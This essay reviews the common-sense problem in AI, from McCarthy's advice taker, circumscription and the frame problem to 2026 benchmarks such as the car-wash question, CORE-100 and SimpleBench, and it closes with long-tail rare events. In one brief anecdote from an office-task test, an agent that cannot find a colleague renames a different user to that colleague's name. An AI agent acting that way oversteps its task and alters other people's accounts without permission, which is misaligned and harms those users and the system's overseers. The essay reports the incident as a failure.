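# Common sense and unanticipated obstacles as limits on AI systems that act in the real world

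## The argument and the ideas behind it

Common sense is the everyday knowledge that lets an ordinary adult handle ordinary situations, together with the ability to apply it unprompted. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to give it to machines since the late 1950s. Many of them say a lack of common sense is why programs that rivalled experts at chess or at diagnosing infections could not do things that a six-year-old does every day. This work has led to a general argument about the limits of AI.

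1. Real tasks leave most of their requirements unsaid.
2. Real tasks run into obstacles that nobody listed in advance.
3. Coping with unsaid requirements and unlisted obstacles takes common sense.
4. AI systems lack common sense.
5. So AI systems cannot act unsupervised in the real world.
6. So AI systems cannot invent things that work in practice.

The two claims about tasks are hard to dispute, since anyone who has run an errand has met both unstated constraints and unanticipated obstacles. An unstated constraint is a condition that is left out of a request but must hold for the action to achieve its goal. For example, someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash does not say that the car has to get there. An unanticipated obstacle is something that blocks a plan and that neither the designers nor the system had planned for.

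The inference from such tasks to a need for common sense is weaker than it looks. A warehouse owner can keep unexpected obstacles off the floor, and a remote operator can take over when a robot stalls. Either way, the work gets done without giving the robot more common sense. The claim that AI lacks common sense is about particular systems at particular times, so it can be true of one generation and false of the next. Common sense is also a matter of degree. A system that judges well nineteen times in twenty has a good deal of it, on one reading of the term, but is still unfit to drive a car alone. Finally, the conclusion about invention assumes that an inventor has to foresee obstacles and cannot simply discover them by testing, a premise missing from the list.

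### Having a fact and using it

In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021), Brachman and Levesque define common sense as the ability to make effective use of ordinary knowledge, gained from experience, to reach ordinary practical goals. Both are computer scientists who spent their careers studying how to represent knowledge in machines. Henry Kautz explains in a 2023 review that their book *Machines Like Us* (2022) distinguishes commonsense knowledge, which consists of facts, patterns and generalisations, from commonsense reasoning, which is the ability to use them.

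Almost every adult knows that fresh paint comes off on clothes, but this knowledge is useful only if it comes to mind before the adult leans on the door. Nobody is asking a question about paint at that moment, so a quiz that shows someone knows the fact doesn't show that they will recall it in time. Brachman and Levesque use a mock trivia question about whether a wheelbarrow weighs more than a grizzly bear to argue that a machine could answer any number of such questions and still act foolishly.

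Most of the systems now in dispute are built around a language model, which is a neural network that learns to predict text and now often images too. A neural network is a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings a computer adjusts during training. Developers then train the language model further to answer and to act. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps. At each step it calls a tool, such as a web browser, or moves a machine, then reads the result and chooses what to do next. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. An apparent failure of common sense can come from the model or the harness. If an agent overwrites a file it should have left alone, the model may have misread the request, or the harness may have dropped the instruction that protected the file.

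### McCarthy's program

The argument goes back to a proposal in John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1960), a paper he had read at a symposium in Teddington, England, in late 1958. Later authors date it to 1958, 1959 or 1960. McCarthy, who coined the name "artificial intelligence", described a program called the advice taker. It would store its knowledge as sentences of formal logic, and a person could improve its behaviour by telling it things, with little knowledge of how it worked. He defined a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself a sufficiently wide class of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows.

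His example is a man at his desk at home who wants to be at the airport. The program starts from sentences such as "the desk is at home," "the car is at home," and "home and the airport are both in the county." It also starts from general rules, such as that a thing at a place is also at any larger place that contains it, that a person can walk between points in the home, and that a person at the car can drive between points in the county. The program deduces a plan from these premises and the goal, and then deduces the plan's first action, walking from the desk to the car.

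McCarthy required the premises to be general statements that anyone who can find their way around would have in memory. Including "one can drive from my home to the airport" as a premise would be cheating, because someone who knows *n* places in the county would need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such sentences. For a thousand places that is 499,500 sentences, and people do not memorize that many.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, told McCarthy that the paper belonged in a journal of half-baked ideas. His main objection, printed with the paper, was that a machine storing millions of facts would have no way to pick out the few that mattered for the problem. He also asked about details the example omitted, such as whether a taxi might be cheaper, when the man had to arrive, how far he had to go, and how fast the car was. McCarthy replied that he had simplified on purpose, and that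 the program was meant to conclude "walk to the car", not to deduce that the man would arrive at the airport. He expected that once researchers had solved the conceptual difficulties in the toy version, adding complexity would be easy.

### The rowboat, and why the list never ends

McCarthy was too hopeful on that last point, because it is impossible to list every condition that an action needs in order to succeed. He later named this the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980).

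McCarthy considers the rule that a person on a river bank with a rowboat can cross the river. For the rule to hold, he notes, the boat must have oars and rowlocks (the brackets that hold the oars), both must be unbroken, and the oars must fit the rowlocks. Any reader can add more conditions: the hull has no hole, the river isn't frozen, and the boat isn't chained to a tree. The list has no end, because each addition brings in new objects, which may or may not matter depending on further conditions. A padlocked chain, for example, doesn't stop someone who has the key, unless the lock has rusted. A very long list would be no better than a short one, because a reasoner would have to confirm every condition before applying the rule, and each addition would make the rule harder to use.

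In the same paper, McCarthy makes the point again with a well-known puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines giving this puzzle to a man who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by the bridge. When told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the man answers that it doesn't rule one out either. If bridges are then ruled out, he proposes a helicopter. When given the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

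McCarthy calls him an inventive dunce, but the man has made no logical mistake, because nothing in the text excludes a bridge or a leak. The other solvers have tacitly assumed that nothing relevant exists beyond what the puzzle mentions or ordinary knowledge supplies. They never had to reject the sea monster because they never considered it. A machine would need to make the same assumption, even though it is sometimes false for any real river.

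In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty called the frame problem. While the qualification problem concerns whether an action will work, the frame problem concerns what the action leaves unchanged. Someone who opens a door assumes that the light stays on, but in formal logic "the door is now open" implies nothing about the light. The obvious solution is to write a separate sentence for every pair of an action and a condition it does not affect, but a hundred actions and a thousand conditions could require nearly 100,000 sentences. Logicians later found more compact solutions. One is a single rule per condition, which states that the condition holds after an action if the action brought it about, or if it held before and the action did not end it. This solves the notational problem, but philosophers still use the name for the broader puzzle of how any reasoner knows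 which of its beliefs to reconsider after an event without going through them all.

### Assuming that nothing is wrong

McCarthy's solution to the rowboat problem was a formal way of jumping to conclusions. It replaces the endless rule with a short one: a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it. A program using this rule assumes that the only things preventing the crossing are those whose existence follows from the known facts. If no missing oar or leak follows from those facts, the program concludes that the boat is usable. McCarthy called the method circumscription because it limits which exceptions count.

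In symbols, let *A* be the known facts and *P* the property to keep as small as possible, such as "prevents the crossing". Circumscription adds, for any candidate property Φ:

*A*(Φ) ∧ ∀*x*(Φ(*x*) → *P*(*x*)) → ∀*x*(*P*(*x*) → Φ(*x*))

The formula means that if Φ could replace *P* in the facts without making them false, and everything with Φ also has *P*, then everything with *P* has Φ. No smaller property would fit the facts, so *P* applies only to what they require. If the facts are that A, B and C are blocks, circumscription lets us conclude that they are the only blocks. If we add the fact that D is a block, that conclusion no longer follows. Ordinary logic cannot express "normally", because in it whatever follows from some premises still follows when more are added.

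McCarthy also applied circumscription to actions. Moving one block onto another succeeds unless something prevents it, and the known obstacles are that one of the two is not a block, that something covers one of them, or that the first is too heavy. A program that circumscribes "prevents" assumes these are the only obstacles, so if it finds none of them, it moves the block without considering others, such as glue. *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1984) generalised this into a policy of assuming that as few aspects of a situation as possible are abnormal.

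Circumscription makes caution manageable but leaves the hardest problem unsolved, because it cannot supply a relevant fact that nobody thought of. Unexpected glue, for example, would be discovered only when the block failed to move. McCarthy stressed that the conclusion is right only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account, and he wrote that circumscription works as a rule of inference in puzzles but only as a rule of conjecture in life. He also admitted that a program would need further rules, specific to each subject, for deciding when to assume there are no other obstacles and when to withdraw that assumption. Even the choice of vocabulary matters, since describing the blocks by their heights instead of by which rests on which can lead to different conclusions.

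Sometimes "as little abnormality as possible" does not pick out a single story. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published the standard example in 1987. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. In the expected story, the gun stays loaded and the victim dies. In a rival story, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim lives. Each story contains one departure from things staying as they are, so minimising abnormality alone cannot choose between them. Later formalisms handle this case correctly.

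Specialists disagree about whether to use probability, which seems the natural alternative. McCarthy thought that it came too late, because people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they have thought of bridges and sea monsters, let alone assigned them probabilities. Kautz argues that an unlimited number of explanations fits any surprise, so a reasoner without probabilities would need an astronomical number of explicit rules for choosing between each pair of explanations in every circumstance. Both objections hold, because McCarthy's concerns which possibilities come to mind and Kautz's concerns how to weigh them afterwards.

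Other researchers began writing the knowledge down. The largest such effort is Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in 1984. Its staff have entered millions of statements by hand, such as "you can't pick something up unless you're near it", and by 2019 it also had more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules. Brachman and Levesque accept that this knowledge is valuable but deny that it amounts to common sense. They see such systems as fact calculators, because a person has to supply the question, define the limits of the problem and start the calculation, and the answer doesn't affect what the system does next.

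### The modern case

Brachman and Levesque argue that AI lacks an account of when common sense comes into play. Much of a normal day consists of routines, such as brushing teeth or driving to work, that take little thought. When something unusual interrupts a routine, people first turn to common sense, quickly using past experience to explain the event or choose what to do next. They turn to slower analysis only if that fails. A machine would therefore need to be able to detect that the routine has been interrupted, find the relevant background knowledge, and abandon one line of thought for another. They found no earlier AI work that addressed this.

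In their book's example, a car on its way to a shop stops at a red light that does not change. As Kautz recounts it, after five minutes the most likely explanation may be a broken signal, and the sensible response is to turn round and cross at the next junction. If it is the fourth of July and a marching band is coming closer, the street has probably closed for a parade, and the driver should look for a route that avoids it or settle for a different shop. The light is stuck in both versions, but the right action depends on knowledge about holidays and bands that no traffic manual contains. Interviewed for TechTarget's *The need for common sense in AI systems*, Levesque said that nobody can know in advance what will happen and write it all down for the machine. The two conclude that no system presented as autonomous should go into service without common sense. This is a demand about deployment,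 and it is weaker than the claim that AI cannot act unsupervised. A builder could ignore it for a long time without consequences.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, have made a related argument since 2015, when they surveyed the available techniques and judged none of them adequate alone. For example, a robot waiter should not pour wine into a glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom, but hardly any text mentions this, and the waiter may need to know it only once. They conjectured that common sense consists largely of such cases, which are each rare but common as a group. If so, a system can make quick early progress on frequent cases and then improve more and more slowly.

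Around the end of 2024, Marcus and Davis made the case again in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, this time against newer approaches. They say that physical simulation of the kind used in video games works only when the task is prediction, the physics is accurate, the measurements are available and precision is useful, and that housework seldom meets all these conditions. Video generators produce images that look right without dividing the world into objects with stable properties. They complain that each new language model avoids its predecessor's mistakes but makes others. Davis had found that an OpenAI model placed the Earth in the sky above an astronaut on the far side of the Moon. They also took examples from a test of 175 simulated office tasks, on which the best model succeeded 24% of the time. One agent wrote plain text into a file whose name ended in ".docx". Another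 could not find a colleague on the company chat, so it changed a different user's name to that colleague's.

Those figures come from models of late 2024 and don't show how the models of 2026 perform. The .docx error is a missed convention, whereas the renamed colleague suggests that an agent followed the wording of its task but missed the purpose. The broader claim, that any one example can be fixed but others will keep appearing, can still be tested on newer models.

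### The reply from training, and what would decide it

The main reply is that large models have learned in training what nobody could write down. People rarely state that a rowboat needs oars, but they write stories in which an oar drifts away and the characters are stranded, and a network predicts the next sentence of such stories better if it has learned that rowboats need oars. No engineer has to list the conditions, and the model doesn't have to work through a list either, because a missing oar affects its predictions when the context makes it relevant. If this is right, training answers both the qualification problem and Bar-Hillel's question about how to pick the relevant facts. The cockroach would then be less of an obstacle than it seems, because a model that has learned enough about dirt, insects and guests could handle the case without having read about that particular glass.

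Some of the critics' objections no longer hold. In TechTarget's *How common is commonsense AI?*, Brachman complained that one cannot give a neural network a little advice, such as that a certain town allows no right turns. A user of a language model can now type exactly that, which is close to what McCarthy wanted from the advice taker. TechTarget also reported that Brachman and Levesque were cautiously excited by language models, which had begun to find connections across huge amounts of text in a way the two could only postulate when their book came out in early 2022. But Levesque said it is not enough for a system to know the right things and recite them on request, because the knowledge has to guide what the system does.

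His reservation suggests what evidence would favour the critics. Models would state a fact correctly when asked but act against it when not asked, and they would do so in newly written situations, across several generations, and much more often than ordinary adults do. The comparison with adults is necessary because human common sense also fails; the same interview mentions that subway stations need signs telling people not to climb down to a live track for something they dropped. The opposite results would support the reply from training. Models would succeed on new cases without hints, and their choices would change when the hidden condition changed, since refusing every boat would not show that a model had noticed the leak in this one.

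Isolated blunders shared online are weak evidence of what AI systems can or can't do, and so are high scores on old test questions that may have been in the training data. Critics can also shield their view from any evidence by attributing every success to mere pattern matching, as enthusiasts can by blaming every failure on an outdated model, but these explanations don't predict what a system will do next.

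Much of the quarrel persists because "common sense" covers several abilities, and a system may be strong in one and poor in another. At least six bear on whether an AI system can act in the world, and all of them can come up in one river crossing:

- Noticing unstated constraints: seeing before setting out that the boat has no oars, although the request was only to get across.
- Meeting rare events: responding sensibly when a tree trunk comes down the current, which no one had thought to mention.
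- Acting physically: getting a wet oar into a rowlock, which takes more than a correct description of how to do it.
- Recovering from failure: noticing in midstream that the boat is drifting, finding the cause and changing the plan.
- Learning unfamiliar rules: working out how an unknown lock gate operates by trying it.
- Knowing when to stop: staying on the bank, or asking someone, when the river is too high.

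## Noticing what a request leaves unsaid

In February 2026, the question of whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away spread across social media. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to get there, but such a short distance is usually a reason to walk. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, as Li, Zhang and colleagues recount in *The Model Says Walk* (2026).

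In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, published a few days later, Wunderlich reported a larger trial for Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service. He gave the models no other instructions and required each to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 of the 53 chose driving. He then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 15 were right some of the time, including GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, and 33 were never right.

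Most wrong answers recommended walking because 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking. Perplexity's Sonar correctly chose driving on the single try, but only on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than the drive. On the ten repeats, it gave the same argument but chose walking every time.

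Wunderlich also had a polling company, Rapidata, put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving, so over a quarter made the mistake the question is known for. He writes that people did better than 48 of the 53 models, but by his own results it was 46, since seven models scored 80% or more.

### Whether the question is misleading

Some defenders of the models blamed the question. We normally ask whether to walk or drive only when both would work, so the wording suggests that walking is sensible. A listener who trusts the speaker might assume that the car is already at the car wash, or that the speaker is going there for another reason. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one such critic, who called the example stupid and unclear.

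The human errors in Wunderlich's poll give this objection some support, as does the screening for a later test by Li and colleagues. Trained volunteers judged 141 everyday scenarios, and the researchers kept only those that met fixed standards for agreement, confidence and natural wording. Their own car-wash scenario failed, and failed again after a rewrite. They don't record which standard it missed.

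But the objection can't explain the whole pattern, because models also fail on questions that people find clear. One of the 100 scenarios that passed is a choice between walking and driving across the street to have new tyres put on a car. It offers walking as an option in the same way, yet at least four of the five people who judged it preferred driving. The ten models that Li and colleagues tested chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

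Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, says that models have since learned the answer to the original question from online discussion of it, so the question is now a poor test for a different reason.

### How the distance and the constraint combine

Li and colleagues first studied seven open-weight models, which are models whose numerical settings anyone can download. A researcher who runs such a model can read off the exact probability that it assigns to each possible next word, instead of collecting answers and counting them. They used these probabilities to calculate a score:

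*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

A positive score means the model assigns walking a higher probability than driving, and a negative score means the reverse. For example, a score of +2.2 means walking is about nine times as probable as driving.

Li and colleagues wrote six versions each of three errands: washing the car, filling its tank, and replacing a flat tyre. Six of the seven models favoured walking in all six versions of the car-wash errand. Across the three errands, those six models favoured driving on 9 of 108 prompts. The tyre errand is weaker evidence than the other two, because driving on a flat tyre can ruin the wheel. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues use driving on a flat tyre as an example of an action whose preconditions are not met.

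They then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. Distance should decide how to go for coffee, but it should make no difference to the car wash. If the need for the car settled the matter, the car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance *d*:

*s*<sub>wash</sub>(*d*) < 0 for all *d*

If the need for the car were only one consideration among others, the car-wash curve would have the same shape as the coffee curve but sit lower by a fixed amount δ:

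*s*<sub>wash</sub>(*d*) ≈ *s*<sub>coffee</sub>(*d*) − δ

All seven models fitted the second description. The two curves had correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, and the constraint lowered the score by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model. Qwen3-32B, a typical case, scored +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash at 10 metres, so the constraint weakened the preference for walking but did not reverse it. The model first favoured driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash, so it still favoured walking to a car wash a kilometre away.

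GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to favour driving in all six versions of the car-wash errand. Its car-wash score still fell as the distance grew, but its preference for walking was weak from the start, at only +0.9 for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to produce the right answer. The model was right only once in ten tries in Wunderlich's trial, where it also had to give a reason.

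The first version of the paper reported that the distance influenced the decision 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal did. The researchers had replaced either the distance or the goal in the question and measured how much the score changed. They give this ratio little weight in the later version because it depends heavily on the replacement text. For the six failing models, it ranges from 8.7 to 38 when the new phrase contradicts the old one, as when "100 km away" replaces "100 m away", and from 1.2 to 19 with vaguer phrases, such as "not far from my home". The distance sweep needs no such replacement text.

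A constraint that only shifts the curve can still lead a model to the right answer. Li and colleagues ran similar sweeps on six of the models, varying the price at a cheaper shop that didn't offer the service and the distance over which someone had to carry a heavy purchase. The curves again had similar shapes, but the shift was large enough that most of the models were right at every value. The car wash question is harder because a short distance is a strong reason to walk and the shift is too small to overcome it.

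### Scoring answers in pairs

A model can also output "drive" without accounting for the need to have the car at the car wash, for instance because it tends to choose whichever option seems safer. A researcher can check for this by asking a second question in which that constraint no longer applies. In Li and colleagues' example, the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, so the car can stay at home and the sensible answer is to walk.

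Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that a model chooses the action the constraint calls for, here driving, when the constraint is active. Let *p*<sub>R</sub> be the probability that it chooses that same action when the constraint has been removed. Selectivity is the difference between them, and balanced accuracy converts it to an ordinary accuracy scale:

*S* = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>

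Balanced accuracy = ½(*p*<sub>A</sub> + 1 − *p*<sub>R</sub>) = (1 + *S*)/2

A model that answers "drive" to the car-wash question and "walk" to the gift-card question has *p*<sub>A</sub> = 1 and *p*<sub>R</sub> = 0, so its selectivity is 1. A model that answers "drive" to both has *p*<sub>A</sub> = 1 and *p*<sub>R</sub> = 1, so its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5, which is chance level. Both models would get a perfect score on a test that included only the car-wash question.

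The 100 scenarios that passed the volunteers' checks make up a test called CORE-100. The two versions of each scenario differ by a small edit, such as changing "couch" to "lamp" in a question about moving something. Each model answered each version seven times by choosing between two labelled options. The last column of the table covers the 16 scenarios in which an object has to be at the destination, as with the car wash.

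| | *p*<sub>A</sub> | *p*<sub>R</sub> | *S* | Balanced accuracy | *p*<sub>A</sub> when an object must be there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 | 0.96 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 1.00 |
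| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 0.28 |

GPT-5.4 chose the required action 92% of the time when the constraint was active and 31% of the time when it was absent, so its selectivity was only 0.61. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed an active constraint, but in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually gave the same answer after the constraint was removed, which put it fourth of the ten models on balanced accuracy. All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed active ones.

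DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model to score above the human raters, and the two were effectively tied, since the model's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 0.92. The human figure is also optimistic. Li and colleagues calculated it from the same ratings they had used to choose the scenarios, after discarding those on which people disagreed. Some raters had also judged earlier drafts of the same scenarios. A new group of people would probably score somewhat lower, so the gap between people and the better models may be smaller than it appears in the table. The results are from July 2026 and don't cover models released since.

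### When an object has to come along

Li and colleagues also built a broader test of 500 prompts, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), and ran it on 14 models. It covers five kinds of constraint: an object has to be at the destination, the chosen means can't do the job, a precondition fails, a business doesn't offer the service, or a step or opening time gets in the way. The models averaged 84.2% on questions where a constraint applied. Constraints that required an object to be at the destination were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models, with an average score of 61.5%, compared with 82% to 93% for the other kinds.

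Models differed widely on these questions. Llama 4 Scout scored 29.4%, GPT-5.4 scored 60.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.1%. Models also differed on CORE-100. All of GPT-5.4's errors on active constraints were in scenarios where an object had to come along, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of those scenarios right. Some language models can therefore already handle such questions when they choose between two options. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower, at 80.6%, on HOB, where it answered in its own words.

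Part of the difficulty may come from misleading cues. In HOB, the questions about a missing object always include a cue about nearness or speed that points to the wrong answer, and nearness was the most misleading of the four cues the researchers tried. On 19 scenarios written with weaker and stronger versions of the same cue, accuracy was 84.3% with the weaker version and 70.0% with the stronger one. To answer correctly, the model has to set aside a rule that is usually right, since most people who ask about a place 50 metres away should walk.

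### Wider tests of everyday reasoning

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) extended the idea to 100 questions in 20 categories. Examples include whether to walk or sail to a dock for a boat repair, and whether someone whose internet connection is down should search online for help or phone the provider. GPT-4o scored 39.7%, GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, and the best of the eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, scored 80.3%. The two hardest categories, at 40% each, were unstated physical constraints and what someone can see from a given position.

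The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 is large enough to take seriously, but BrainBench has several faults. Each category has only five questions, so one question is worth 20 points of the category's score. Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people but had no formal human baseline. He says that each model answered every question ten times, which would make 1,000 answers per model, but he gives the total as 300. The published category scores fit three runs better. For example, extended reasoning raised one category by 26.7 points, which is 4 answers out of 15 and can't result from 50 answers. Three questions never got a correct answer from any model, so they may be very hard or their official answers may be debatable.

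SimpleBench, another set of trick questions, does have a human baseline. Nine people averaged 83.7%, according to SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. The test has 213 questions about space, time and social situations, each with six possible answers, and each model takes it five times, according to *SimpleBench*, a page by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

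Models have improved quickly on SimpleBench. GPT-4o scored 17.8%, when guessing would give about 17%. By late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led the leaderboard with 76.4%. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 81.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 79.6%, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko.

By September 2026, some models appear to have passed the human average. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by a web browser company, copied the leaderboard on 8 September and lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%. Tabbit labels these figures unverified, and the introduction on SimpleBench's own page, which may be out of date, still describes Claude Fable, at 81.9%, as the top model.

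Even if the newer scores are right, they show the best model roughly tied with people rather than clearly ahead. The nine people answered 25 questions each, or 225 in total. If we treat those answers as independent, the margin of error is about five points in either direction, which is larger than the model's lead. But the claim that ordinary people clearly outperform the best models on these questions no longer has good support.

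Language models have also come to do well on older tests of common sense. In 2012, Levesque, Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd schema challenge, in which a machine has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it the suitcase. By about 2020, the best language models answered around nine in ten correctly. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a described scene, and PIQA asks practical questions such as which of two ways is better for cutting glass. Tang notes that leading models now come close to human scores on most tests of this generation. These scores are weak evidence of how a model will handle the car wash question, because the tests ask for everyday knowledge directly, while that question requires it without asking for it. Models also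 still get a few of the old questions wrong. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly fails one from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, although people get it wrong too.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, says that the models that fail the car-wash question are usually small or have this feature switched off, and that a model is more likely to succeed the more it can write.

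Wunderlich's results are partly consistent with this. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice, and Sonar Reasoning Pro was never right. A model that starts from the wrong question can use its extra text to compare fuel costs.

Extended reasoning produces only small average gains on wider tests. On BrainBench, it added 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. Tang found that it helped with questions about social intentions but lowered GPT-5.4's score on simple physics, and he suggests that further reasoning can lead models to abandon a correct first answer. Each category has so few answers that these differences could also be due to chance. On SimpleBench's 2025 leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 46.4% with extended reasoning and 44.9% without it.

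Li and colleagues asked four models to think step by step, and no model's selectivity changed by more than 0.013. But the models were already running with their default reasoning settings, so this shows only that the extra instruction did little. The large gains on SimpleBench came from newer models, which differ from older ones in much more than the length of their reasoning.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

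In Brachman and Levesque's terms, a model that recommends walking to a car wash may lack the knowledge that the car has to be there, or it may have that knowledge and not use it.

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tried to separate a lack of knowledge from a failure to use it by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question under six sets of instructions, 20 times each. With no instructions, the model was never right. When Jo added details about the user's car and where it was parked, it was right 30% of the time. When he instead told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering, it was right 85% of the time. Those instructions contain no information about cars, so the model must already have had the knowledge it needed, and stating the task led it to use that knowledge.

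The improvement depended on the rest of the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6, used the same instructions and got 100 correct answers out of 100, all of which mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. With the same instructions inside a long prompt of the kind commercial products use, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one such prompt and 6 of 20 with another. So the harness can determine whether a model uses something it knows.

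A reminder may also make a model more cautious without making it better at noticing which constraints apply. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for success before answering, its score on HOB rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, the same instruction lowered its selectivity by 0.04, because the model applied absent constraints more often. They tested three such instructions on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations gave a statistically reliable improvement, of 0.04. When the models were asked to imagine that the most obvious resource was unavailable, DeepSeek R1 applied absent constraints 31 percentage points more often. Neither Jo's study nor the follow-up used a paired question such as the gift-card version, so the higher scores alone don't show that the instructions made the models more selective.

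Stating the constraint outright works better. CORE-100 includes versions that add a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", and others that add an irrelevant clause of the same length about the couch's fabric. The relevant clause raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points more than the irrelevant one, and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12. Models that rarely missed the constraint gained little. Llama 4 Scout had probably learned that couches are heavy, although this experiment can't rule out that the clause supplied a missing fact.

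Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. They wrote 1,145 requests that can't work as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station, and surrounded each with numbers that invite calculation. To count as correct, a model had to point out the problem and decline to produce a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, at 54.8%, and GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%. The models did worse when a request contained more numbers.

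These scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that a strong model had already failed. They also counted an answer as a failure if it gave both a warning and a plan, although a user might find the warning enough. GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but went along with the request in 44.0% of all cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 21.7%. When the researchers took such cases and asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task, the models could often supply it. This is less surprising given that the models had already noticed the problem. The result tells us less about the requests that a model carried out without comment, which made up 31.1% of the total even for Claude Opus 4.7.

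On balance, the evidence suggests that models have the relevant knowledge but don't apply it, at least for ordinary facts about cars, couches and spoons. This supports Levesque's warning that reciting a fact is different from being guided by it, and leaves Bar-Hillel's question of how a machine picks out the facts that matter only partially answered. The best models of 2026 do notice most unstated constraints in short written questions, so the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that language models cannot notice them. On CORE-100, these models' more common mistake was to act on a constraint that wasn't there.

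## Why rare events cannot all be listed in advance

The people who wrote those test questions already knew the catch in each one. Traffic also produces situations that nobody anticipated. Marcus and Davis argued, using the example of the cockroach in the wine glass, that such cases are individually rare but common as a group. Engineers call this pattern the long tail.

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd event on the road, and each kind happens once every 10 million miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet any particular kind about once in a thousand years, but would meet some odd event about ten times a year.

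How often odd events happen doesn't show how many kinds are still to come. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company that belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. If there were 10,000 kinds of odd event, each happening once in 10 million miles, the fleet would have met each kind about 27 times on average. With a million kinds, each happening once in a billion miles, odd events would be just as frequent, but the fleet would have met only about 24% of the kinds.

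### Estimating what has not happened yet

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Let *N* be the number of events in a log and *N*<sub>1</sub> the number of kinds that appear in it exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is:

*P*(the next event is of a new kind) ≈ *N*<sub>1</sub> / *N*

Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 odd events, and 600 kinds of event appear in the log only once. The chance that the next odd event is of a new kind is about 600/10,000, or 6%. If the fleet meets 1,000 odd events a week, about 60 of them will be of kinds not in the log.

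This works because the next event on the road is much like an event removed at random from the log. The removed event's kind would be missing from the rest of the log only if it had appeared once, which is true of 600 of the 10,000 events. The chance that the next event is of a new kind is therefore about 6 percent.

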